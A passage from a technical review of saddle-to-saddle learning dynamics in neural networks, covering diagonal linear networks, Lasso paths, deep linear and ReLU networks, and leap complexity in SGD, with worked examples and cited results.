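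But the running sums are (1, 0.9, 0.5). The second coefficient needs only another 0.1, which takes 0.33 units of time, while the third needs another 0.5, which takes 1 unit. The network therefore goes to (0.72, 0.47, 0) at time 1.33 and adds the third coefficient at time 2. It never visits (1, 0, 0.5), although that solution has a lower loss than (0.72, 0.47, 0).

The running sum records the earlier plateaus, and the network stores it in the sizes of weights that are still too small to affect the loss. If α is 10^-10, the second coefficient is about 0.005 when the first one switches on, and the third is about 5 × 10^-11. The third is then a hundred million times smaller than the second, and a higher growth rate cannot make up for that difference.

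The same gap limits how far greedy low-rank learning applies, because the assumption that Li and colleagues made about later saddles can fail in a diagonal network. Here the weights reach the saddle with almost no component in the steepest direction, since the ratio of the third coefficient to the second goes to zero as α does.

Applying the curvature rule at every saddle would turn training into orthogonal matching pursuit, a 1993 method that repeatedly adds the feature most strongly correlated with the remaining error and refits all the chosen coefficients without sign conditions. In the two-feature example, this method would go straight from (0.2, 0) to the true coefficients. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) builds a training method on a similar greedy rule, which chooses new neurons using only the current saddle. Under certain assumptions, its training method is equivalent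 to orthogonal matching pursuit on diagonal networks, so it can select different features than gradient flow does.

### Data on which coefficients only switch on

If the features are perpendicular and have equal, suitably scaled lengths, the coefficients do not interact. Each slope at zero equals the true coefficient, so coefficient i switches on at time 1/|β_i| and goes directly to its final value. The largest coefficients switch on first, as the strongest modes do in a linear network with whitened inputs.

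Pesme and Flammarion show that this remains approximately true under two conditions. The first is the restricted isometry property, which means that the features in every small set are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. The second is a sufficient gap between the sizes of successive true coefficients, and between the smallest one and zero. If r of the true coefficients are nonzero, training then takes exactly r jumps and never switches a coefficient off.

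These conditions are strict. For true coefficients 3, 2 and 1, the proof requires the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, restricted to any six features, to be within about 0.027 of 1. Under that condition, it guarantees that the coefficient 3 switches on between times 0.29 and 0.40, the 2 between 0.40 and 0.67, and the 1 between 0.67 and 2.

*Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) gave the first proof of a complete path with interacting coefficients, but for a different class of data. It studied coefficients of the form u_i²/4, which cannot be negative, and assumed that every feature correlates positively with the output and that no two features correlate positively with each other. These assumptions rule out having more features than examples. They also ensure that fitting one feature never reduces the slope of another, so coefficients only grow and never switch off.

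Berthier also derived a formula for the total training time. If all coefficients start at the same small size ε, then in units of ln(1/ε) the last one switches on at the largest value, over all i, of

(M⁻¹1)_i / β_i,

where M is XᵀX, 1 is a vector of ones and β_i is the final coefficient. For perpendicular features of length 1, this reduces to one over the smallest coefficient.

Even on such data, coefficients need not appear in order of usefulness. In one of Berthier's simulations with four features, the last coefficient to switch on produced the largest drop in the loss. Something similar can happen with two features, because each can mask most of the other's effect until both are in the model. If their correlation is −0.9 and their slopes at zero are 1 and 0.9, the first jump lowers half the summed squared error by 0.5 and the second by 8.5.

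### Where the path ends

With more features than examples, many sets of coefficients usually fit the data exactly. The path ends at the set with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Minimizing this norm tends to produce sparse solutions, with many coefficients equal to zero.

The running sum s gives a short proof that no exact fit has a smaller ℓ1 norm than the final solution. Every slope vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the final s is too, and it can be written as Xᵀr for some vector r. The sum of s_i β_i is therefore the same for all coefficients β that fit the data exactly, because it equals the dot product of r with the outputs. For the final solution, this sum is the ℓ1 norm, because s_i is the sign of β_i wherever β_i is nonzero. For any other exact fit, the sum is at most that fit's ℓ1 norm, because no s_i exceeds 1 in absolute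 value.

Zhao and colleagues give a dataset that shows what the path can look like. It has two examples, with features (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) and outputs 1 and 0. Taking half the summed squared error as the loss, the algorithm gives these steps:

| Rescaled time | Visited solution | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
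| 4 to 5.6 | (0, 0, 1.4, 0) | 0.02 |
| After 5.6 | (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) | 0 |

Between times 1 and 4, the network uses only the first feature, but the final solution does not use that feature. Starting from very large weights, the same network would end at about (0.64, −0.10, 0.59, −0.39), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Woodworth and colleagues described the limits of small and large initialization in 2020, along with the range of solutions between them.

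The end point also depends on the power of α at which each weight starts, although multiplying some of the initial weights by a constant makes no difference in the limit. If the first feature's weights start at order √α, its running sum only has to reach ½, so the network keeps that feature and ends at (1, 0, 0, −0.71). This solution minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm in which the first coefficient counts half as much. Zhao and colleagues prove that weighted norms of this kind describe the end points of a broader class of diagonal networks, including deeper ones. In 2023, Boix-Adsera and colleagues extended the diagonal analysis to transformer attention weights, under stronger assumptions about the training path.

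### The Lasso as an average over time

The Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, also uses the ℓ1 norm, ‖β‖₁. It minimizes L(β) + λ‖β‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ falls from a large value, the solution moves continuously from zero towards an exact fit, adding features along the way. These solutions form the Lasso path.

At a Lasso solution, every g_i/λ lies between −1 and 1, and it equals the sign of β_i wherever β_i is nonzero. If we set λ = 1/t, these are the conditions on the running sum of a diagonal network, except that t times the current slope replaces the sum of all past slopes, so the two paths differ. Between times 10 and 13.3 in the two-feature example, the network's first coefficient stays at 0.2, while the Lasso's rises gradually from 0 to 0.05. The Lasso solution depends only on λ, so its standard algorithm can start from any point on the path,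 whereas the algorithm of Pesme and Flammarion needs the history stored in s.

Averaging the network's coefficients over time brings them much closer to the Lasso path. For a squared-error loss, the slope is a linear function of β, so the sum of past slopes equals t times the slope at the average β. In *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, Berthier (2025) uses this to prove that, as α goes to zero, the average over rescaled time from 0 to t minimizes the Lasso objective with λ = 1/t. The proof requires t times each Lasso coefficient to move in only one direction as t grows. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four features.

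The two-feature example violates the condition. The average and the Lasso solution agree until time 13.3, when the network drops its first coefficient abruptly and the Lasso begins to shrink it gradually. At time 16.7, the average is (0.04, 0.32) and the Lasso solution is (0, 0.4). The Lasso objective at the average is still within 0.4% of its minimum. Berthier also bounds this gap for general data, and the gap stays below 4% in the simulations shown in the paper.

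Stopping training earlier is therefore similar to using a stronger sparsity penalty, but only for the averaged coefficients. The network's current coefficients are unpenalized fits to the active features, so they are not shrunk towards zero as Lasso coefficients are.

### Finite initial weights and test error

The results so far describe the limit as α goes to zero. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, instead keep α finite and let the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from physics that replaces the many interacting coefficients with a single typical one. The theory represents the effect of all the other coefficients as a random force and computes that force's statistics.

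For small α, they recover the first plateau and the successive jumps, which they call the search phase and the descent phase. With unlimited data and uncorrelated features, a coefficient with true value w switches on at time of about 2 ln(1/α)/|w|. This matches the earlier rule of 1/|β_i| in rescaled time, except for a factor of 2 that appears because their equations run at half the speed.

Their theory also predicts the error on new data. When the true coefficients are sparse and there are more features than examples, a smaller α gives a lower test error at the end of training, because the final solution is closer to the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. But a smaller α slows training even after the plateaus, because the loss shrinks at a lower exponential rate near the end.

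Simulations with 500 features, about a tenth of them relevant, agreed closely with these predictions. The predicted final errors were also accurate in a test with 100 samples and 200 features from a gene-expression dataset. The convergence rates in that test differed from the theory, although training was still slower for smaller α. Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove their mean-field equations only for a slightly modified network whose weights have a cutoff. They derive the phases and convergence rates with non-rigorous methods.

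The same analysis shows that test error can also drop late and suddenly when the initial weights are large. If α is large and the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights with coefficient λ, training is lazy at first, and the network fits the training data but generalizes poorly. The penalty gradually removes the influence of the large initialization. At about time 2 ln(α)/λ, the network moves quickly to a sparse solution, and its test error drops long after its training error did.

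## Deeper networks and the length of the first plateau

In the networks described so far, each mode or coefficient is a product of two weights, and the first plateau lasts about ln(1/α) divided by a growth rate. With a third small layer, its length grows in proportion to 1/α instead, and each further small layer multiplies that length by roughly another 1/α.

### A chain of equal weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by r weights in turn, all equal to w, and the input has variance 1. Let Γ be the input-output correlation, meaning the average product of the input and the desired output. Gradient flow on half the average squared error gives

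dw/dt = w^(r−1)(Γ − w^r).

The factor w^(r−1) is the product of the other weights. While w is small, w^r is negligible and dw/dt ≈ Γw^(r−1). Integrating from α to a threshold b gives the wait:

- (b − α)/Γ for r = 1
- ln(b/α)/Γ for r = 2
- (α^(−(r−2)) − b^(−(r−2)))/((r − 2)Γ) for r ≥ 3

| Small weights in the chain | Wait from 0.01 to 0.1 (Γ = 1) | Wait from 0.001 to 0.1 (Γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
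| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Longer chains also spend more of the wait close to their initial values. With four weights, half of the 4,950 time units pass while w grows from 0.01 to 0.014, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 48 units. For r ≥ 3, dividing time by ln(1/α) no longer keeps the jump times finite as α goes to zero, but dividing it by α^(−(r−2)) does.

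### Separate steps from larger weights

The longer wait helps separate the steps of incremental learning without requiring extremely small initial weights. For the earlier matrix with singular values 4 and 2, a three-layer linear network whose weights start aligned with the modes at α = 10^-3 jumps at times of about 250 and 500, compared with 1.9 and 3.6 for two layers. When the first mode jumps, the weights along the second have only doubled, to 0.002, whereas with two layers they have grown to about 0.045.

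At either depth, the second jump comes later than the first by a factor of about s1/s2, the ratio of the singular values. The steps are distinct if the wait between the jumps is long compared with the jumps themselves, and a deeper network meets this condition at a larger α. For the earlier pair of singular values, 1.1 and 1, a two-layer network needed initial weights below about 6 × 10^-11 for distinct steps, while a three-layer network needs them only below 0.045 by the same standard. At these scales, both networks take a little over 20 units of time to learn the stronger mode. This is consistent with the finding by Gissin and colleagues that deeper networks need initial weights that are only polynomially small.

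A long first plateau also does not necessarily mean that depth slows the rest of training. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) treats escape from the plateau separately from the power-law decline in loss that follows, which it measures from the moment of escape.

### Random weights in deep linear networks

A wide network with random weights has many directions in which it could leave zero, and its width affects how close it starts to a saddle. Jacot and colleagues studied linear networks with L layers, N units in each hidden layer and random weights of variance N^(−γ), so that α = N^(−γ/2). As N grows, γ determines what lies near the starting point:

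- If γ is below 1 (but at least 1 − 1/L), the start gets closer to a global minimum and farther from every saddle. Training becomes lazy.
- If γ is 1, the nearest minimum and the nearest saddle both stay at a distance of order 1.
- If γ is above 1, the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks as N^(−(γ−1)/2), while the minima stay at a distance of order 1.

With γ = 2, for example, a network 100 times wider starts ten times closer to a saddle. In experiments, widening a four-layer network removed its plateaus when γ was below 1, left their length roughly unchanged at γ = 1, and lengthened them when γ was above 1.

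Jacot and colleagues fix the width and let α go to zero. They prove that gradient flow goes from the saddle at zero to the neighborhood of a critical point where every weight matrix has rank 1, and that along the way the network behaves as if it had one unit per hidden layer. The escape time is of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2, as in the chain. The theorem requires the gradient at zero to have a single largest singular value. The result holds with probability 1 for up to three layers. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees it only with probability at least 1/2, because the weights could get stuck at the first saddle or at others connected to it.

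The rest of the path, through saddles of rank 2, 3 and so on, is a conjecture. One obstacle to a proof is that the weights may reach the rank-1 saddle with too small a component along the fastest way out, a case that Li and colleagues excluded by assumption. The other arises only with three or more layers. At zero, the loss is then flat to second order in every direction, but at the rank-1 saddle it curves upwards in directions that change the mode already learned and stays flat in the directions that lead out. The analysis at zero therefore does not carry over directly.

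Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, extended the first step to some nonlinear networks. They consider networks whose output is multiplied by c^k when all weights are multiplied by c. For k above 2, the escape time is of order α^(−(k−2)). A two-layer network whose hidden units square their input has k = 3, so its escape time is the same as that of a three-layer linear network, up to a constant factor. The exponent depends on how the output scales with the weights, not directly on the number of layers. Kumar and Haupt prove that the weights come close to a next saddle or a minimum, under conditions on the initial direction and if the path out of zero stays bounded. They do not describe how the weights leave that saddle. Their theorem excludes standard ReLU networks, whose hidden units pass positive inputs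 through and block negative ones.

### Accuracy can change before the loss does

A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so its accuracy can change while its outputs are still too small to affect the loss. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found that accuracy often rises early in the first plateau, falls to a low point around the time the loss starts to drop, and then recovers. They observed this in ReLU networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Linear networks on MNIST showed the same pattern with two or three layers, but not with one.

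In wide linear networks, training first adds a tiny multiple of the whole target matrix to the random initial function. Once this part outweighs the random part, the network ranks the classes as it will at the end of training. The strongest mode then outgrows the others, and the ranking becomes that of the rank-1 solution, which is less accurate on the standard image datasets that Gusev and colleagues checked. For networks with three or more layers and inputs with equal variance in every direction, they combine this argument with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues to prove that accuracy rises and then falls. The proof holds in the limit where α goes to zero first and width then goes to infinity. Nobody has proved that accuracy later recovers from the same random starts.

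A test for transient capabilities that scores the network only at its visited solutions would miss this peak, because the peak occurs while the network's function is still close to zero.

### Only the small layers count

In practice, the layers of a network may start at different scales. Rawal and DeWeese worked out the first escape for single-output networks whose first r layers start at scale α and whose remaining layers start at ordinary scale. The hidden units use a smooth activation function, such as tanh, that is zero at zero and has a positive slope there.

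The chain equation uses one number w for all the small weights, so it can describe a real network only if its small layers grow together. In a linear network they do, because gradient flow preserves the difference between the summed squared weights of neighboring layers. Scaling up either layer by 1% has the same effect on the output, so training changes both sums at the same rate. With an activation function φ between the layers, the two effects differ, because scaling the earlier layer changes the input z of φ and scaling the later one changes the effect of its output. The mismatch is proportional to

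zφ′(z) − φ(z).

For tanh, this is about −(2/3)z³. At z = 0.01, its magnitude is less than one millionth, while tanh(z) is about 0.01. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the accumulated mismatch stays small until the escape, so the small layers remain approximately balanced and the chain describes their growth.

The input-output correlation Γ is now the length of a vector, the average of the desired output times the input vector. The escape time has the same three forms as in the chain:

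- of order 1/Γ for one small layer
- of order ln(1/α)/Γ for two
- of order α^(−(r−2))/Γ for three or more

Total depth does not appear because the ordinary layers stay nearly constant before the escape. The gradient for a small layer contains one small factor from each of the other r − 1 small layers, while the gradient for an ordinary layer contains all r small factors, so ordinary layers change even more slowly. In a chain of ten weights with Γ = 1, two starting at 0.01 and eight at 1, the small weights reach 0.1 after about 2.3 units of time. If all ten start at 0.01, this takes about 10^15 units. The ordinary layers can still change the time by a constant factor. In the chain with two small weights, starting the other eight at 0.8 instead of 1 makes it about six times longer.

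Rawal and DeWeese tested the law by simulating networks with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted a constant multiplier to the escape time at the smallest initial scale, then predicted the times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched the medians over 12 random starts. Because each r has its own fitted multiplier, this test supports the predicted dependence on α but not the absolute length of the wait. The multiplier for r = 4, which should be the same at every scale, drifted by about 1% when the initial scale was 27% of the threshold and by about 10% at 60%. The drift was almost identical for three activation functions.

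The dependence on Γ also held on real images. A multiplier fitted to one MNIST condition predicted escape times on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For targets built from class labels, Rawal and DeWeese fitted a separate multiplier, again to one MNIST condition, and the predictions were just as close. The predictions remained accurate when training used finite steps and random batches of examples.

The law requires Γ to be positive, which excludes a target such as x² when the input x is symmetric around zero. It also requires the initial function to correlate positively with the linear part of the target. If the output weights are random and equally likely to have either sign, half of all initializations fail this second condition, and the theorem does not cover them.

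### Several features can leave together

Rawal and DeWeese show that a network can start learning several features together at the first escape, rather than one at a time as the earlier examples suggest. Their targets are sums of several nonlinear features, each depending on one direction of the input. When its weights are near zero, the network is almost linear and responds only to the linear part of each feature. With a single output, these parts add up to one vector, and the network grows along it.

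Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and the target contains two features in perpendicular directions with strengths 3 and 1. If each feature had its own output, a linear network with small enough initial weights would learn the stronger one first. With one shared output, the network's correlations with the two features grow together, in a ratio of 3 to 1. In simulations with three features, the growth of one correlation predicted the other two without any fitted constants.

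Features can also cancel each other. If two features have equal strength, widening the angle between their directions from 90 to 170 degrees makes the combined vector about eight times shorter and the first plateau about eight times longer, even though neither feature's strength changes. Across 18 conditions, Γ predicted escape times with an average error of about 0.8%, compared with about 38% when using only the strongest feature.

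The diagonal networks in the previous section also had one output, but they learned features separately because each feature had its own pair of weights and its coefficient could grow independently. In a fully connected network, the number of directions that can grow at the first escape depends on the rank of the correlation between inputs and outputs, which is 1 for a single output. The joint escape involves only the linear parts of the features. The network may still learn their nonlinear parts one by one afterwards, but the theory of Rawal and DeWeese doesn't cover what happens after the first escape.

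### Escape directions in deep ReLU networks

At many saddles, the weights escape by growing exponentially along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, that have negative eigenvalues. For a smooth network with three or more layers, the Hessian at zero weights has no negative eigenvalues. A ReLU network is not smooth at zero weights because each unit's response has a kink at zero, so the usual polynomial approximation of its loss is unavailable there.

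Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, use a different approximation. Near zero weights, the outputs are small, so the loss is approximately a constant plus a term F that is linear in the outputs. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies F by c^L. This makes it possible to follow the direction of the weight vector separately from its length. The direction changes until it reaches a vector ρ that satisfies

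∇F(ρ) = −sρ.

If s is positive, ρ is an escape direction and s is its speed. The weights then grow in a straight line, and their length increases at a rate proportional to s times the length raised to the power L − 1, as in the chain. A network can have many escape directions, and the optimal one has the largest speed.

In a deep linear network, every layer has rank 1 along the optimal direction. Bantzis and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for ReLU networks, which gets stronger with depth. In layer ℓ, counted from the input, the largest singular value of the weight matrix exceeds all others by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). In deep layers, the activations are also close to rank 1, and the ReLU has little effect on them.

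The theorem guarantees that in layers with ℓ > c², the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a fraction 8c/(√ℓ − c) of the sum of squared singular values. Here c = R√(2 ln R), and R is the size of the inputs times the size of the loss's slopes at zero output, divided by the optimal speed. If R is 2, the bound falls below 100% only after layer 449, so it gives no information about most networks in use. In practice, the effect was much stronger than the bound guarantees. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6.

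In the early layers, the optimal direction can have rank greater than 1. Bantzis and colleagues place eight points evenly around a circle, with targets that alternate between 1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the best direction with rank 1 in every layer has speed √2 − 1, or about 0.41, while a direction with rank 2 in the first layer has speed 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks found the faster direction more often. However, the low-rank theorem describes only the optimal direction, and finding it can be computationally intractable in the worst case, even for shallow networks.

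For later saddles, Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that each escape raises the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the network's function can pass. For example, a function of 100 inputs that depends only on their sum has bottleneck rank 1, however complicated that dependence is. In the MNIST experiment, a second large singular value appeared towards the end of training, which fits this idea. A proof would have to show that the nearly rank-1 layers stay that way until the next saddle, but the balance between layers that guarantees this in linear networks holds only in a weaker form for ReLU networks. The plateaus were also more distinct with six layers than with four, so Bantzis and colleagues suspect that clear steps in ReLU networks require both depth and small initial weights.

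## Two-layer nonlinear networks that add neurons or inputs in steps

For deep ReLU networks, the path after the first saddle is still a conjecture. For two-layer ReLU networks with perpendicular inputs, we know the whole path. The network fits its training examples in groups, and one more hidden neuron becomes large at each jump. Two-layer networks can also learn in steps when the output depends on only a few of many inputs and the network has to learn which ones. ReLU networks can stop permanently at a simple solution.

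### Neurons turn before they grow

A neuron in a two-layer ReLU network has a vector of input weights w and an output weight a, and it adds a·max(0, w · x) to the network's output h(x). It is active on an example if w · x is positive. Let the n training inputs x_i be perpendicular and of length 1, with desired outputs y_i, and let the loss be the sum of squared errors divided by 2n. Gradient flow for each neuron is

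dw/dt = aD,  da/dt = w · D,

where D is the sum of (y_i − h(x_i))x_i over the examples on which the neuron is active, divided by n.

Suppose the size of a starts equal to the length of w, with both of order α. Gradient flow preserves this equality, so w changes at a speed proportional to its own length. The neuron's direction therefore turns at a speed independent of α. As in linear networks, if α is small enough, the neuron finishes aligning while its weights are still tiny.

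A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the examples with positive outputs on which it is active. It turns away from those with negative outputs until it is inactive on them. Because the inputs are perpendicular, only example i can change w · x_i, and only while the neuron is active on it. Once a neuron is inactive on an example, it therefore stays inactive on it.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved what path training takes, from start to finish, when at least one positive neuron is initially active on every positive example and at least one negative neuron on every negative example. The network fits all examples of one sign, stays near a saddle for a while, and then fits the rest. Each jump happens at about ln(1/α)/r, where r is the square root of the sum of squared outputs of that sign,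 divided by n. As α goes to zero, the final network approaches one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all networks that fit the data.

They tested this on two points, with output −1 at x = −0.5 and output 1 at x = 2. A constant second input of 1 makes the two input vectors perpendicular. A network with 60 neurons jumped away from the saddle at zero after about 5,000 steps and from the next saddle after about 11,000. In the limit of small α, the theory predicts that the second jump takes place at twice the time of the first. Between the jumps, the predicted function is 0.2 max(0, 2x + 1), which is correct at x = 2 and zero at x = −0.5. The second jump subtracts 0.8 max(0, 1 − 0.5x). At x = 0, the output goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to −0.6, although neither training output moves away from its target.

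### One neuron activates at each saddle

The favorable start is unrealistic for large datasets. A random neuron has a positive output weight and is active on all k positive examples with probability 2^−(k+1), so 500 positive examples would require around 10^151 neurons. Town, Lewis and colleagues removed this requirement in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) and found a procedure that computes the path without training.

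Assign to each neuron the examples on which it starts out active and whose outputs have the same sign as its output weight. Define its progress p so that its length is about α^(1 − p). Progress starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the neuron becomes large. In rescaled time, the procedure is:

1. Increase each small neuron's progress at a rate equal to the square root of the sum of squared outputs of its unfitted examples, divided by n.
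2. When a neuron's progress reaches 1, let it jump to the size and direction that fit all its unfitted examples.
3. Mark those examples as fitted, which slows any other neuron that shares them, and return to step 1.
4. Stop when no small neuron has an unfitted example left.

Suppose there are four examples, with outputs 4, 3, 1.25 and 1.5, and three positive neurons. Neuron A has examples 1 and 2, neuron B has examples 2 and 3, and neuron C has only example 4.

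| Rescaled time | Examples fitted | Progress of B at the end | Progress of C at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | None | 0.65 | 0.30 | 3.60 |
| 0.8 to 1.92 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 1.92 to 2.67 | 1, 2, 3 | – | 1 | 0.28 |
| After 2.67 | All | – | – | 0 |

When A jumps, it fits example 2, which it shares with B. B's rate then drops from 0.81 to 0.31, below C's rate of 0.375, but B still jumps before C because it had already covered 65% of the distance when A jumped. With α = 10^-10, B's length at that point is about 3 × 10^-4 and C's is 10^-7. A neuron's length reflects how much it grew at earlier saddles, as the running sums do in a diagonal linear network. Here too, the network can visit a solution that is not the best available, since fitting example 4 before example 3 would have lowered the loss further.

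In this setting, a neuron's progress never falls, whereas the running sums in a diagonal network can reverse. Training examples also stay fitted once the network fits them, so a capability that appears and later disappears would have to involve inputs outside the training data.

Town and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to this process as α goes to zero, in the same sense as for diagonal linear networks. The theorem requires every example to belong to some neuron, every neuron to have at least one example, no two neurons to have the same set of examples, and no two jump times to be equal. In a test with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times. The initial weights were of size e^−500, so the program had to track the logarithm of their scale separately.

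Positive and negative outputs produce two independent sequences of jumps. Soon after training starts, the positive neurons are inactive on all negative examples, and the negative neurons are inactive on all positive ones. The loss then splits into two parts that depend on different weights, and each set of weights follows its own gradient flow. The full loss curve interleaves the two sequences, so Town and colleagues tested only positive outputs to show one sequence clearly.

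The number of neurons needed to fit the data grows only logarithmically with n. A random neuron has the right sign for a given example with probability 1/2 and is active on it with probability 1/2, so all m neurons miss the example with probability (3/4)^m. The chance that this happens for at least one of n examples is at most n(3/4)^m. To keep this bound below 1%, a network needs about 40 neurons for 1,000 examples and about 64 for a million. Dana and colleagues proved in 2025 that a width of order log n is enough to fit the data, but did not determine how large the final weights are.

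Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign, so the network fits nearly all examples after about log₂ n jumps per sign. Town and colleagues use this to bound the sum of squared weights. If all outputs are 1 or −1 and both signs have many examples, the sum is, with high probability, at most five times the smallest possible value.

These results depend on perpendicular inputs, which are possible only if there are at least as many input dimensions as examples. Boursier and colleagues found that with other data, neurons can keep turning while they grow. They also found that the intermediate saddle disappears when the initial weights are larger, even with perpendicular inputs.

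### Finding the relevant inputs

The next setting has many inputs, of which only a few affect the output. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies how many steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) a network needs when each step uses a new random example. In one version of the problem, the d inputs are independent random bits, each 1 or −1.

Any function of a few bits is a weighted sum of products of those bits. In any ordering of these products, each product introduces some number of bits that have not appeared in earlier ones. The largest of these numbers depends on the ordering, and the function's leap is the smallest value it can take.

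The function x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has leap 1 because each term adds one new bit. Such functions are called staircases. The product x1x2x3 has leap 3 because all three bits appear at once. For Gaussian inputs, the definition uses Hermite polynomials instead of products of bits, and a new input counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial.

Training one small neuron with a smooth activation function φ shows why x1x2x3 is hard to learn. While the network's output is near zero, the average gradient changes w1 at a rate proportional to the average of x2x3φ′(w · x), which is approximately a constant times w2w3. The same holds for the other two weights, so the three weights grow like the chain of three small layers in the previous section. Random initial weights are of size about d^(−1/2), so they take a time of order √d to escape from near zero. The average gradient is also small compared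 with the noise from single examples, so SGD has to take small steps. In the proofs by Abbe and colleagues, the step size is of order d^(−3/2), apart from logarithmic factors and the scale of the output weights, so the escape takes about √d / d^(−3/2) = d² steps.

In the staircase function, the term x1 makes w1 grow at a rate that doesn't depend on other weights being large. Once w1 is large, x1x2 makes w2 grow just as fast, and x1x2x3 then does the same for w3. The network therefore needs only about d steps. With d = 1,000, the staircase takes on the order of a thousand steps and x1x2x3 alone takes on the order of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

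| Target | Leap | SGD steps, up to logarithms | Examples needed with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | d | at least order d³ |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 2 | d | at least order d³ |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | d² | at least order d³ |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | d² | at least order d⁶ |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | d⁵ | at least order d⁶ |

Adding a simpler term to a target can therefore make the whole target faster to learn. A method with fixed features, such as lazy training, does not benefit, because the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the largest product.

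The steps are visible if the leaps are large enough. In one simulation with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues used a target with products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, where each product included all the bits of the previous one. The network learned them one after another, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. But when they trained a network on x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with d = 50, its weights aligned with the three relevant bits in fewer than 5,000 steps, and the loss showed no plateaus.

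A network can find the relevant inputs and still fit the target poorly. With Gaussian inputs and the same three-term target, a two-layer network found the relevant inputs quickly but had trouble fitting the products. A five-layer network fitted them faster.

### Which learning times have proofs

The general rule is a conjecture that a fully connected network trained with ordinary SGD needs about d^(max(leap − 1, 1)) steps, up to logarithmic factors, for both random bits and Gaussian inputs. It allows exceptions for special choices of the coefficients of the products. In 2022, an earlier paper by the same three researchers proved that two-layer networks can learn x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 from random bits in a number of steps proportional to d.

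For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues prove the upper bound only for Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains the first layer before the second and keeps the first-layer weights within fixed limits. The target is a sum of nested products, each of which adds at least two to the count. They prove that the first layer finds all relevant inputs, in sequence, within about d^(leap − 1) steps. For some of these targets, including x1x2x3 and x1x2 + x1x2x3x4, they also prove that the second layer then fits the function.

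The proof is less precise about the length of individual plateaus. At a constant step size, it gives longer plateaus before the smaller leaps than the simulations show. Abbe and colleagues recover the expected plateau lengths by changing the step size during training, but only when the leaps increase in size along the path.

They also prove lower bounds for algorithms that learn about the data only through noisy averages of the output multiplied by functions of the input. When the inputs are random bits, such an algorithm needs at least on the order of d^leap queries. This matches the conjecture if each SGD step counts as d operations. But SGD uses individual examples instead of noisy averages, so the bound does not prove that SGD must be this slow.

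### How small neurons choose a direction

Small neurons also settle on a direction when the inputs are not perpendicular. *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) studies networks whose output is multiplied by c² when all weights are multiplied by c, such as two-layer ReLU networks. It defines the neural correlation function as the sum, over training examples, of the desired output times the network's output.

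When the weights are near zero, gradient flow approximately performs gradient ascent on this function. While the weights are still small, either their direction approaches a stationary point of the function among weight vectors of fixed length, or they shrink to a tiny fraction of their initial size. In an illustration with 20 neurons and 50 training inputs, the neurons' directions settled while the loss barely changed.

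Kumar and Haupt prove a similar result for certain later saddles, where some weights are large and the rest are close to zero. The small weights change to increase their output's correlation with the remaining errors instead of the desired outputs. This is why, for perpendicular inputs, only the unfitted examples affect a small neuron's growth.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* extends this result to deeper fully connected networks, at saddles where some neurons have only zero incoming and outgoing weights. It proves that gradient flow stays near such a saddle long enough for the direction of the small weights to settle. In the paper's experiments, the weights then escaped and approached another saddle of the same kind. Neurons whose weights had become zero before the escape kept zero weights until the network reached the next saddle.

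The Neuron Pursuit algorithm uses this pattern to build a network. It starts with one neuron in each hidden layer, chooses the initial weights, and trains the network. It then adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, trains the whole network, and repeats.

A greedy choice of this kind can take a shorter path than gradient flow. In the four-example problem above, a neuron pointing in the direction most strongly correlated with the outputs is active on all four examples, so it could fit them all by itself. Gradient flow takes three jumps because none of its three neurons starts active on all four.

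### Solutions that the network never leaves

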